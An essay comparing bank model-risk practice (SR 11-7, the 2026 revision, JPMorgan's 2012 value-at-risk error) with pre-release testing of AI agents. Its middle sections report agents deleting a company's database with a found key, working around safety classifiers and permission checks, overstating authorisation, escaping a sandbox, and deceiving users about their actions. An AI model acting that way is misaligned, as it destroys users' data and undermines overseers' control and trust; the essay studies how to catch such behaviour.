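# Bank model risk management as a template for testing AI agents before release

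## How banks check their models and how AI developers test agents

Model risk management consists of the rules and staff a bank uses to develop, check, monitor and limit the quantitative models it relies on. A model is a method that turns input data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a trading desk might lose tomorrow. If an estimate is wrong, or if someone uses a sound model for a job it does not fit, the bank can lose money, misstate its accounts or turn away customers it should have served. The chance of such harm is called model risk by both bankers and supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks continuously and can demand information and changes.

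AI developers now have a comparable problem. They release models that power AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools, with little human review. Before release, developers have to judge whether an agent's actions will cause harm that nobody asked for, and the methods for judging this are only a few years old. Bank practice is older, and supervisors have documented much of it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced US guidance from 2011, but it excludes agents. AI developers could still borrow from bank practice, though people disagree about how much of it would work on agents.

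### The life of a credit score

Suppose a bank wants a score for people who apply for personal loans. The developers, usually statisticians who work in or close to the lending business, begin by writing down the score's purpose, such as estimating the probability that an applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. This purpose determines which old loans belong in the data and what will later count as an error.

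The developers collect loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, choose inputs such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and fit a formula. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of default with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with z = −3 has an estimated default probability of about 4.7 per cent, and one with z = −2 about 12 per cent. The developers then test the formula on loans they kept out of the fitting and on loans from a later period, because a formula fitted in a boom may do badly in a recession. Lending managers can help at this stage by asking about results that surprise them.

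Next the score goes to validators, who did not build it. They assess whether the model works as expected for its stated use, and where it fails. The Federal Reserve divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness (whether the design, data and assumptions make sense), outcomes analysis (how the estimates compare with what borrowers did) and ongoing monitoring. A validator might notice, for instance, that the bank has repayment histories only for people it accepted. If the bank now plans to lend to some applicants whom its old rules turned away, the accuracy that the developers measured does not cover those loans.

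Supervisors want this review to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Standing is the easiest of these to overlook, but a validator who finds a flaw and cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

In large banks, a committee of senior risk and business managers commonly decides whether a credit-scoring model may be used. The committee can attach limits to its approval, such as a maximum loan size or a ban on using the model for applicants without a credit history. Validation generally comes first, but the Federal Reserve allows exceptions for urgent business needs. In those cases, the bank can restrict the model or monitor it more closely until the validators finish.

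Loan officers, or the software that handles online applications, then apply the score, and the bank lists it in its model inventory. If the small-business lenders start using it for shopkeepers, the bank has a new use to analyse, even though the formula is unchanged. The bank monitors the score for as long as it is in use. The unit that owns the score typically produces the monitoring reports, and risk staff review them. Suppose that applicants in one group have an estimated default probability of 4 per cent, but 6 per cent of them default. If that gap is outside the range the bank had set, the developers may adjust the formula, add a manual correction or build a new formula.

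Banks call this division of labour the three lines of defence. The business that builds and uses the model is the first line and is responsible for the risk. Independent risk staff, including the validators, are the second. Internal audit is the third. Auditors check whether the validation was rigorous and whether people followed the bank's policies, but they do not repeat the validation. For example, they might pick twenty models from the inventory and check how the developers dealt with each of the validators' findings. All three lines work for the same bank, which is one reason supervisors review the process from outside. The Federal Reserve also cautions that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank is organised.

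### Value-at-risk, backtests and stress tests

A trading desk needs a different kind of estimate, called value-at-risk. This is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. For a probability of 1 per cent and a period of one day, it is the smallest amount for which the probability of losing more than that amount in a day is at most 1 per cent.

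A simple way to estimate value-at-risk is to calculate what today's portfolio would have lost on each of the last 100 trading days. If the two largest losses are $9 million and $6 million, the loss exceeded $6 million on one day in 100, so the one-day value-at-risk at 99 per cent is $6 million. In practice, banks use more data and often more elaborate methods. Value-at-risk marks where the worst 1 per cent of days begins but doesn't measure how bad those days get. If the largest loss in this example were $90 million instead of $9 million, the value-at-risk would still be $6 million.

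A backtest compares the results of a model or strategy with past data or realised outcomes. To backtest a value-at-risk model, a bank counts exceptions, which are days when the actual loss exceeds the forecast. If a 99 per cent model is accurate, the bank should expect two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A stress test estimates what would happen to a bank or a whole banking system under a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third. A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as a bank running out of capital, and works back to the conditions that would cause it.

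### Agents and unintended effects

An AI agent usually consists of a large language model and software that carries out the model's instructions. The user sets a goal, and the model produces an instruction, such as a command to run or a file to open. The software carries it out and returns the result, then the model produces the next instruction. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. When a bank uses a credit score, it can have a rule or a loan officer make the lending decision, whereas an agent's software carries out each instruction directly unless someone has added a step where a person must approve it.

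In April 2026, the startup PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with a Claude Opus model from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task and used it to delete the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the agent afterwards produced an apology, as Mallett (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss in October 2026, when an agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season.

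The PocketOS deletion is an unintended effect, meaning a harmful consequence of an agent's actions that neither its developer nor its user asked for. This definition excludes misuse, where a user wants the harm, as when a criminal has an agent break into a network. It applies regardless of whose mistake led to the harm. Anthropic trained the model, another company built the tool around it, and PocketOS had a usable key in its code and kept its backups within the agent's reach. Anthropic could not have tested the model on PocketOS's own systems before release, but it could have tested more generally what the model does when it finds a key that nobody offered it.

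### How a developer tests a model before release

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and a fair guide to practice in late 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

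Some of the tests measure what the model could do, whether or not it would. Anthropic judged that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic set these thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. For some tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

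Unintended effects depend more on what a model tends to do, which developers test with simulated tasks. In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model typically plays the user and the surrounding systems while another scores the record. On this audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or report unfinished tasks as complete. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested its GPT-6 Astra model in realistic browsing and office environments for actions such as unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access, and reported an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on the company's internal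 use of Codex, its coding agent. This is closer to a bank's reliance on past records because the tasks come from real work.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a model. They try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards, or they use prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or file to see whether an agent that reads them will follow them. Before the release of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn listed the company's steps as internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

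Anthropic also monitored version 5.1 in use inside the company, and these observations may be the most useful in the card on unintended effects. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers (programs that block risky requests) or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subordinate agents with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model did these things to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The PocketOS deletion seems to have happened for the same reason. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model). That rate is low, but a rate just below 0.01 per cent would still produce nearly 100 cases per million completions.

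Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. Outside evaluators test various versions, and their input contributes to the launch decision. One of them saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that outside testing can change a model before launch. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's November model on 26 October. It reported that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The finding concerned misuse, but a bank validator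 would recognise the process of finding a flaw, having it corrected and testing again.

The last step is the release decision, and a bad result on one test does not settle it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in live use. Anthropic still released it in September. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model acted deceptively, took actions without the user's permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) likewise reports that the agent did not stay within the scope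 of its tasks. Pre-release tests can therefore lead a developer to cancel a release over the kind of behaviour that produces unintended effects.

It is less clear how bad a result must be for a model to cross a risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's judgements about its risk categories are still "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and agrees that the new model fell short of the higher biology threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it, as a bank's validators would with a credit score.

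### What developers might borrow

The case for learning from older fields predates these releases. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that AI companies have developed their safety practices in isolation, sometimes giving new names to old ideas, and that their safeguards do not always match the level of risk. The essay concedes that AI risk has an unusual combination of traits: it changes quickly, often involves an adversary, covers many kinds of harm, and affects society at large as well as the company. But other fields have dealt with each of these traits individually. The essay borrows from finance the practice of giving each type of risk a named owner and having the owners meet as a committee, and from general corporate risk management the use of both internal and external auditors.

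That is a good argument for borrowing the way banks organise people, but a weaker one for thinking that the technical core of bank practice, comparing estimates with outcomes, would work on an agent. A developer could appoint validators with the power to delay a launch, or fix its thresholds before seeing the results, whatever kind of system it was testing. Outcomes analysis depends more on the system being tested. A credit score has one stated job, and the bank can later check it against thousands of repaid and unpaid loans. An agent may do almost anything a user can do at a keyboard, and the harms that matter most may be too rare to count. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas the logistic formula behind a credit score gives the same answer whether or not a validator is watching.

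Banks also buy models from outside vendors, who sell one product to many lenders and may keep its workings secret, so the contrast with AI developers is less stark than it looks. The Federal Reserve still expects each bank to validate the product for its own use. By analogy, companies that deploy agents would do part of the testing, which a small startup is badly placed to do. Bank guidance treats model risk mainly as a danger to the bank that uses the model, so that bank has its own reasons to look for errors. At PocketOS, by contrast, the customer lost the data, not the developer whose release tests might have caught the behaviour.

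The question is which bank practices would help developers find more unintended effects before releasing an agent, and which would make the tests look rigorous but depend on features that agents don't have.

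## The US guidance of 2011 and the 2026 version that leaves out AI agents

US banks worked under the same guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Before the 2008 crisis, banks had relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, attributes part of the damage to a lack of independent challenge.

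Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation. The agencies' 2011 guidance also covered how a bank develops a model, uses it and assigns responsibility for it. An AI developer could adopt much of this with modest changes, but some parts don't transfer. Federal Reserve economists published their own mapping in 2026.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to data to produce quantitative estimates. The inputs can be opinions, such as a loan officer's rating of a company's managers, as long as the output is a number. A language model meets this definition in a narrow sense, because at each step it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software picks one. But someone who runs a coding agent gets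 a finished program or a deleted file, not those probabilities, and the 2011 definition doesn't cover that kind of output.

The agencies built the guidance around effective challenge, which they thought depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the statistics. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies suggested a record of cases where the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of what validators found.

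They also explained why a model's users can't do this job alone. Users tend to challenge results that hurt them but not results that help them. A product team at an AI developer presumably has the same bias, and if it wants to launch an agent, it will examine a test more closely when the agent fails than when it passes.

Under the 2011 guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. At an AI developer, this would mean that a group outside the training and product teams could stop a release, or confine the agent to settings where it can't delete or buy anything. Such a group guarantees little by itself, since JPMorgan's value-at-risk model passed an independent review before the bank's large trading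 loss of 2012.

To assess a model's **conceptual soundness**, validators read the developers' documents, compare the model with alternatives and do sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. With the logistic formula from the credit score, raising z from −3 to −2.9 raises the estimated default probability from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent. If a small change in an applicant's income moved the estimate to 30 per cent, the validator would suspect that the model was unstable.

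An agent's developer could run similar experiments on a task, for example by leaving an access key in one copy of a folder and removing it from another. The results would be harder to generalise. Income is a number, so a validator who has tried a few values can infer something about the values in between. Plain-language instructions have no such scale, and adding one sentence can lead an agent to delete something when it would otherwise have asked permission. The developer therefore learns much less about instructions it hasn't tried.

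Reviewing documents may be more useful here, because a validator could ask what the developer rewarded during training. If an agent was rewarded for finishing tasks and not penalized for getting around a permission check, the workarounds that Anthropic later caught in its internal monitoring are unsurprising.

In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that a model in use still receives the right data, that nobody has changed its code without approval, and that its estimates stay reasonably close to those of comparable models. The agencies also wanted banks to study overrides, when staff ignore or reverse a model's output, because many overrides suggest that the model needs work.

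Tracking overrides would transfer rather well to agents. People override an agent when they refuse a permission it requests, stop it halfway or undo what it did. A developer that recorded these overrides, with its customers' consent, would have a running record of actions that users didn't want. The record would still leave out damage that nobody noticed, or that people noticed too late to override, as at PocketOS, where they had only nine seconds.

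The agencies set a minimum of one review a year and asked for new validation after any material change. The annual minimum would hardly matter for AI developers. Anthropic published its system card for version 5.1 in September and released version 5.2 in November, so a change would prompt every review.

Outcomes analysis needs a forecast, an outcome and a range within which the two may differ. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people whose estimated default probability is 4 per cent. If the estimate is right and the borrowers default independently of one another, the bank should expect 40 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6. Sixty defaults would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number, which is hard to attribute to chance. The agencies wanted banks to make such comparisons on a period that the developers had not used to build the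 model, and to work out whether a miss came from an omitted factor, a wrong assumption or chance.

In most agent tests, the developer reports how often the agent misbehaved in simulated tasks but doesn't predict how often it will do so in real ones, so there is no forecast to check. OpenAI's forecast of misbehaviour from simulated deployment comes closest to the 2011 method, because a validator could compare it with what happens after release. To follow the method fully, a developer would state before launch how often it expects the agent to, for example, delete something without being asked, and how far the real rate may differ from that forecast before someone has to investigate.

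When a bank lacked the data to validate a model properly, the agencies advised it to write down the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and compensate with other controls. I expect that none of this advice depends on the model being statistical.

 A developer is often in this position with rare harms, and could restrict an agent's permissions on the same grounds.

### The revision of April 2026

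On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosened much of the rest.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without statistical, economic or financial theory fall outside |
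| Harm from models | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Serious flaws | Restrict or stop use until fixed; reject the model if too severe | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Outside the scope |

The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complicated models. But no bank will face supervisory criticism merely for not complying, for example by skipping a validation. In a footnote, the agencies keep the right to act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

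A developer who wants a template should probably start from the 2011 text. In the 2026 version, the agencies still expect validators to have the standing to bring about changes, but they no longer state that a bank should withhold or reject a seriously flawed model. They are also more lenient about using a model before its validation is finished. They no longer mention a timetable for finishing the validation, which was one of the controls they wanted on temporary exceptions in 2011. The exception for an "urgent business need" could cover almost any launch in an industry where competitors release new models every few weeks.

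The narrower account of harm is also a problem. If an AI developer copied it and put itself in the bank's place, a customer's lost database would count as harm only to the extent that it cost the developer money.

The passage on aggregate risk, which the agencies carried over from 2011, suits AI developers better. Under it, banks should consider how their models interact, and whether several of them share data, methods or assumptions that could fail together. One language model may run coding tools, office assistants and customer-service agents at thousands of companies, so a single bad tendency would turn up in all of them. Testing each agent alone would not reveal how errors spread between agents. As American Banker points out, the output of one agent in a business process becomes the input of the next, and a flawed decision can spread through the chain.

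The agencies' guidance on vendors also closely fits AI developers, because they are vendors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to obtain evidence of how a vendor's product works, test results, and a clear account of its limitations and of uses that may cause problems. System cards supply much of this. A large bank can choose another vendor if the answers are poor, but a startup that uses a model through another company's coding tool has less bargaining power.

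Footnote 3 of the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies did not claim that validation fails on agents. The guidance still covers other machine learning, so a fraud detector trained on past transactions counts as a model. The agencies also said that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance.

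Commentators disagree about whether this was wise. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the new text for making room for innovation. The essay in American Banker agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had slowed careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Another American Banker opinion essay, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the footnote as a judgement about how fast the technology is changing that leaves banks with a duty to govern it, and the footnote's wording supports this interpretation.

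### What supervisors did next

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no rules but often comes before them. In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. In June, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan.

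The OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to three people who spoke to the reporters. Examiners asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank had a "kill switch" for it, and who had the authority to use that switch. They also asked how the bank would stop using a vendor after a safety breach. These questions are more about permissions and intervention than accuracy, and an AI developer could ask its own product team nearly all of them before a release.

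State authorities, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, moved in the same direction. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to act on AI in finance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted their appeal with the approach of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

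On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued the most detailed federal document, a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the OCC's new term for AI. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and creates no requirements. Banks don't even have to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026).

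Its main idea is that controls could be stricter for agents that might do more harm. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its consequences, how much authority the bank hands over and how closely people watch, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance, by contrast, reserves the word "model" for complex methods and leaves out simple rule-based software. The November approach looks better for AI agents.

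Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for validating and monitoring AI under the OCC's framework, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work because AI systems change quickly, depend on outside suppliers and can respond differently to the same input. They may monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Before deployment, a bank may also document which systems an agent can access, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. If PocketOS had written such a document, someone might have noticed that the agent had access to the backups.

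Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its *Guideline E-23* on model risk management in September 2025, effective May 2027. The guideline names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It also refers to methods that generate "results", where the US agencies refer to quantitative estimates, so a Canadian bank would find it hard to argue that an agent falls outside the definition because it doesn't produce a number. This wider definition settles who has to deal with agents, but not whether the usual ways of validating a model work on them.

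### Hsu's case against treating AI as a model

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, thinks they don't. In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, he warns of category errors, in which supervisors put a new risk in an old category because it seems close enough. Before 2008, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was corporate debt or a security made from slices of mortgage bonds. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors sorted deposits into several established types, but the depositors who ran were the uninsured ones. In both cases the error went unnoticed until the damage had begun.

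Banks have separate controls for models, software and purchased services. Hsu observes that ChatGPT calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software and comes from an outside supplier. A bank that handles it only as a model will neglect the other risks, and a bank that applies all three sets of controls may still miss properties peculiar to AI. Hsu names five: users can ask for anything in ordinary language, the workings are opaque, the system behaves in ways nobody programmed, it can take actions, and banks depend on outside companies for it. Hsu concludes that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models and that evaluations suit them better. The two activities are similar, but someone who is good at validation may be poor at evaluations.

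The comparison is persuasive about skill. A validator who has spent ten years on credit scores may not know how to build a simulated office for an agent or notice that the agent has found a way out of it. But SR 11-7 already required competence in the particular kind of model, so this is a reason to hire different validators and doesn't show that developers can do without independent review. An evaluation can also be part of a validation in the 2011 guidance's sense, which is checking that a system performs as expected for its intended use. Hsu even recommends running a second AI model in parallel and comparing the answers, which bank validators would recognise as benchmarking.

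Two of the five properties, dependence on outside companies and opacity, seem to change little besides the methods. Banks have long dealt with dependence on outside companies, and the problem mostly disappears for the developer that trained the model. Opacity is more serious, because a validator can't trace why an agent would delete a database. But the Federal Reserve accepts interpretability measures or benchmarking where a review of the theory is impractical, and it kept other kinds of machine learning within its guidance. Hsu would have staff use the reasoning steps that an AI model writes out to see where it went wrong and correct it. That works only to the extent that the written steps reflect what led to the action, and a validator would have to test whether they do.

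Free-form input is a bigger problem for testing. The validator of a credit-scoring model can test each of a short list of inputs at its extremes. An agent's input includes every file and web page it reads, some of which may contain hostile instructions. Red-teaming can find inputs that make the agent fail, but it can't establish the full range of inputs the agent could meet, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a credit-scoring model. A developer can partly make up for this by approving the agent for a narrower use.

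Part of outcomes analysis fails when an agent does things nobody programmed it to do. A model that values bonds can be wrong only about the value of bonds, so the validator knows what to compare. An agent asked to fix a bug might also email a customer. Developers can list harms, such as deletions, purchases and messages, then forecast and count each one much as a bank counts defaults. But some unintended effects will be harms that nobody listed, and for those there is no forecast and perhaps no count.

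Ordinary backtesting does not work for agents because they can act. A bank can run a new credit score over old loans because the records already show who repaid. A developer cannot test a new agent on an earlier agent's records in the same way, because once the new agent takes a different step, such as opening another folder, the records no longer show what would have happened next. The developer has to build a simulated environment, and someone then has to validate the simulation. Because agents act, there is also less time to correct them. A bank that finds a score drifting can adjust it before most of the loans go bad, while an agent with the wrong permissions may have done all its damage before the first monitoring report.

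## JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model, which passed independent review

SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a new value-at-risk model for its Chief Investment Office. The bank's Model Review Group, which was part of the risk division rather than the trading office, had reviewed the model first. On the day the model took effect, the office reported a value-at-risk of $66 million, half the $132 million the old model would have given. Over the next two months, the traders greatly enlarged a portfolio that had caused concern, and in 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank returned to the old model in May.

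A task force of JPMorgan managers published the bank's account in January 2013. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) in March, after its staff had collected nearly 90,000 documents and interviewed bank employees and regulators. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the bank's account an inside job, noting that the task force's views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. That complaint is fair about blame, but the task force was hard on the bank about the model, and the Senate staff relied on the task force's findings for much of the technical detail. The two reports therefore don't independently confirm the spreadsheet error. Several of the London traders also refused to speak to the Senate staff.

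### A model ordered by the desk it measured

The Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Most of the money was in conservative investments. One part, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Traders could use them to bet on or against defaults.

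JPMorgan set one-day value-at-risk limits of $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank, at 95 per cent confidence. The bank used a slightly unusual calculation, averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve, that average almost exactly equals the 95 per cent value-at-risk.

Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio's trading, asked for the new model, and Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, built it. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics and had worked at Los Alamos, but had never designed a value-at-risk model. He adapted a model he was already writing for another purpose, spent about two months on it in late 2011, and told the subcommittee that he felt rushed. A central group normally developed or oversaw the bank's risk models. JPMorgan described having the office build its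 own as somewhat unusual but within its policy.

The bank said it changed the model because new international capital rules were coming and the old model overstated risk. There was some evidence for the second reason. Hagan pointed out that losses should have exceeded the bank's 95 per cent figure on about one day in twenty, but they had never done so in the previous year. If the days were independent, the chance of such a year under an accurate model would be about three in a million. The old figures were therefore probably too high for the calm market of 2011, though that isn't evidence that the new ones were right.

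The office also stood to benefit from lower numbers. JPMorgan had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier holdings more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must hold. In December, Martin-Artajo sent the head of the office a plan to cut them by $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing models. The value-at-risk model accounted for only $0.5 billion of that $7 billion. The traders may still have sincerely believed that all these models exaggerated their risk. But by Hagan's own description, the method should have produced higher results. When they came out lower, he could not say exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

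### Two weeks in January

On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's limit for four days. When the office's chief risk officer asked what had happened and how it would be resolved, Keith Stephan, its senior market risk officer in London, recommended discussing the approval schedule for the new model with the reviewers that day. Stephan had designed the old model, and the documentation named him as co-author of the new one.

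On 23 January, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved an increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. The risk staff expected the new model to be in place by then. Also on 23 January, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The reviewers therefore had about a week to approve a model that their superiors had already based a decision on.

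The reviewers did note that running the model meant copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, which was prone to error. They also found a flaw that made the risk look smaller: the model gave some rarely traded derivatives the same price day after day. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) explains that this made the portfolio look less volatile than it was, because a price that never moves adds nothing to measured volatility.

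The reviewers did only a little backtesting because the office lacked the data for more, and they did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. The bank usually ran two models side by side for several months before switching, which would probably have been enough to reveal the error here. If a 95 per cent value-at-risk is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty, again assuming a bell curve. Over three months of trading, that means about twelve or thirteen such days instead of three.

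Staff agreed by email to start using the model before the review was finished if the January tests looked all right. The Model Review Group approved it on 30 January, with effect from the 27th. The group had asked for action plans, including one to automate the spreadsheets, but nobody set dates for completing them. The office never carried them out, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked. Hagan kept typing data into several spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours. He told the subcommittee that he never received enough money to build a database.

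### Dividing by the sum

The bank found the best-known error only after the losses. It was in the calculation of day-to-day changes in hazard rates (the estimated rates at which companies default) and in correlation estimates. Hagan had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values:

relative change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. As the sum is twice the average, every relative change came out at half its proper size.

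Suppose a company's hazard rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. The change is 0.2 and the average is 2.1, so the correct relative change is 9.5 per cent. The spreadsheet would divide 0.2 by 4.2 and give 4.8 per cent. The error halves every daily change, whether up or down, so it also halves the standard deviation of the changes, which is the usual measure of volatility.

For example, a portfolio might lose $5 million for each 1 per cent relative rise in the hazard rate. If the rate's daily changes follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 4 per cent, the 95 per cent value-at-risk is 1.645 × 4 × $5 million, or about $33 million. The faulty spreadsheet halves the standard deviation to 2 per cent, which reduces the calculated value-at-risk to about $16 million.

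This formula may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million. The task force said only that the error "likely" halved volatility and lowered the value-at-risk. The model had other inputs and other faults, such as the unchanging prices and a component that Hagan had added without the reviewers' approval. The portfolio's size also mattered. By 6 April the new model gave a value-at-risk of $68 million, when the old one would have given $192 million.

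The teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) accurately describes the model as one that the bank had not properly implemented. A review that covered only the theory would have missed the error, because the formula Hagan intended was reasonable. To catch it, a reviewer had to recalculate a few cells or ask why the answer had halved. The same applies to a test of an AI agent, because the idea behind the test may be sound while the script that counts harmful actions misses half of them.

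### The limit that stayed at $95 million

When a bank changes how it measures risk, it should also set a new limit. Someone at JPMorgan recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million when the model changed, but the bank kept the $95 million limit because the office was already reviewing all its limits. With reported value-at-risk at $66 million, the traders had room under the limit that they had not had the week before.

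The portfolio's net notional value, the face amount of its contracts after subtracting offsetting positions, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The office did not exceed its value-at-risk limit again under the new model, although it would have been over the limit continuously from mid-January under the old one.

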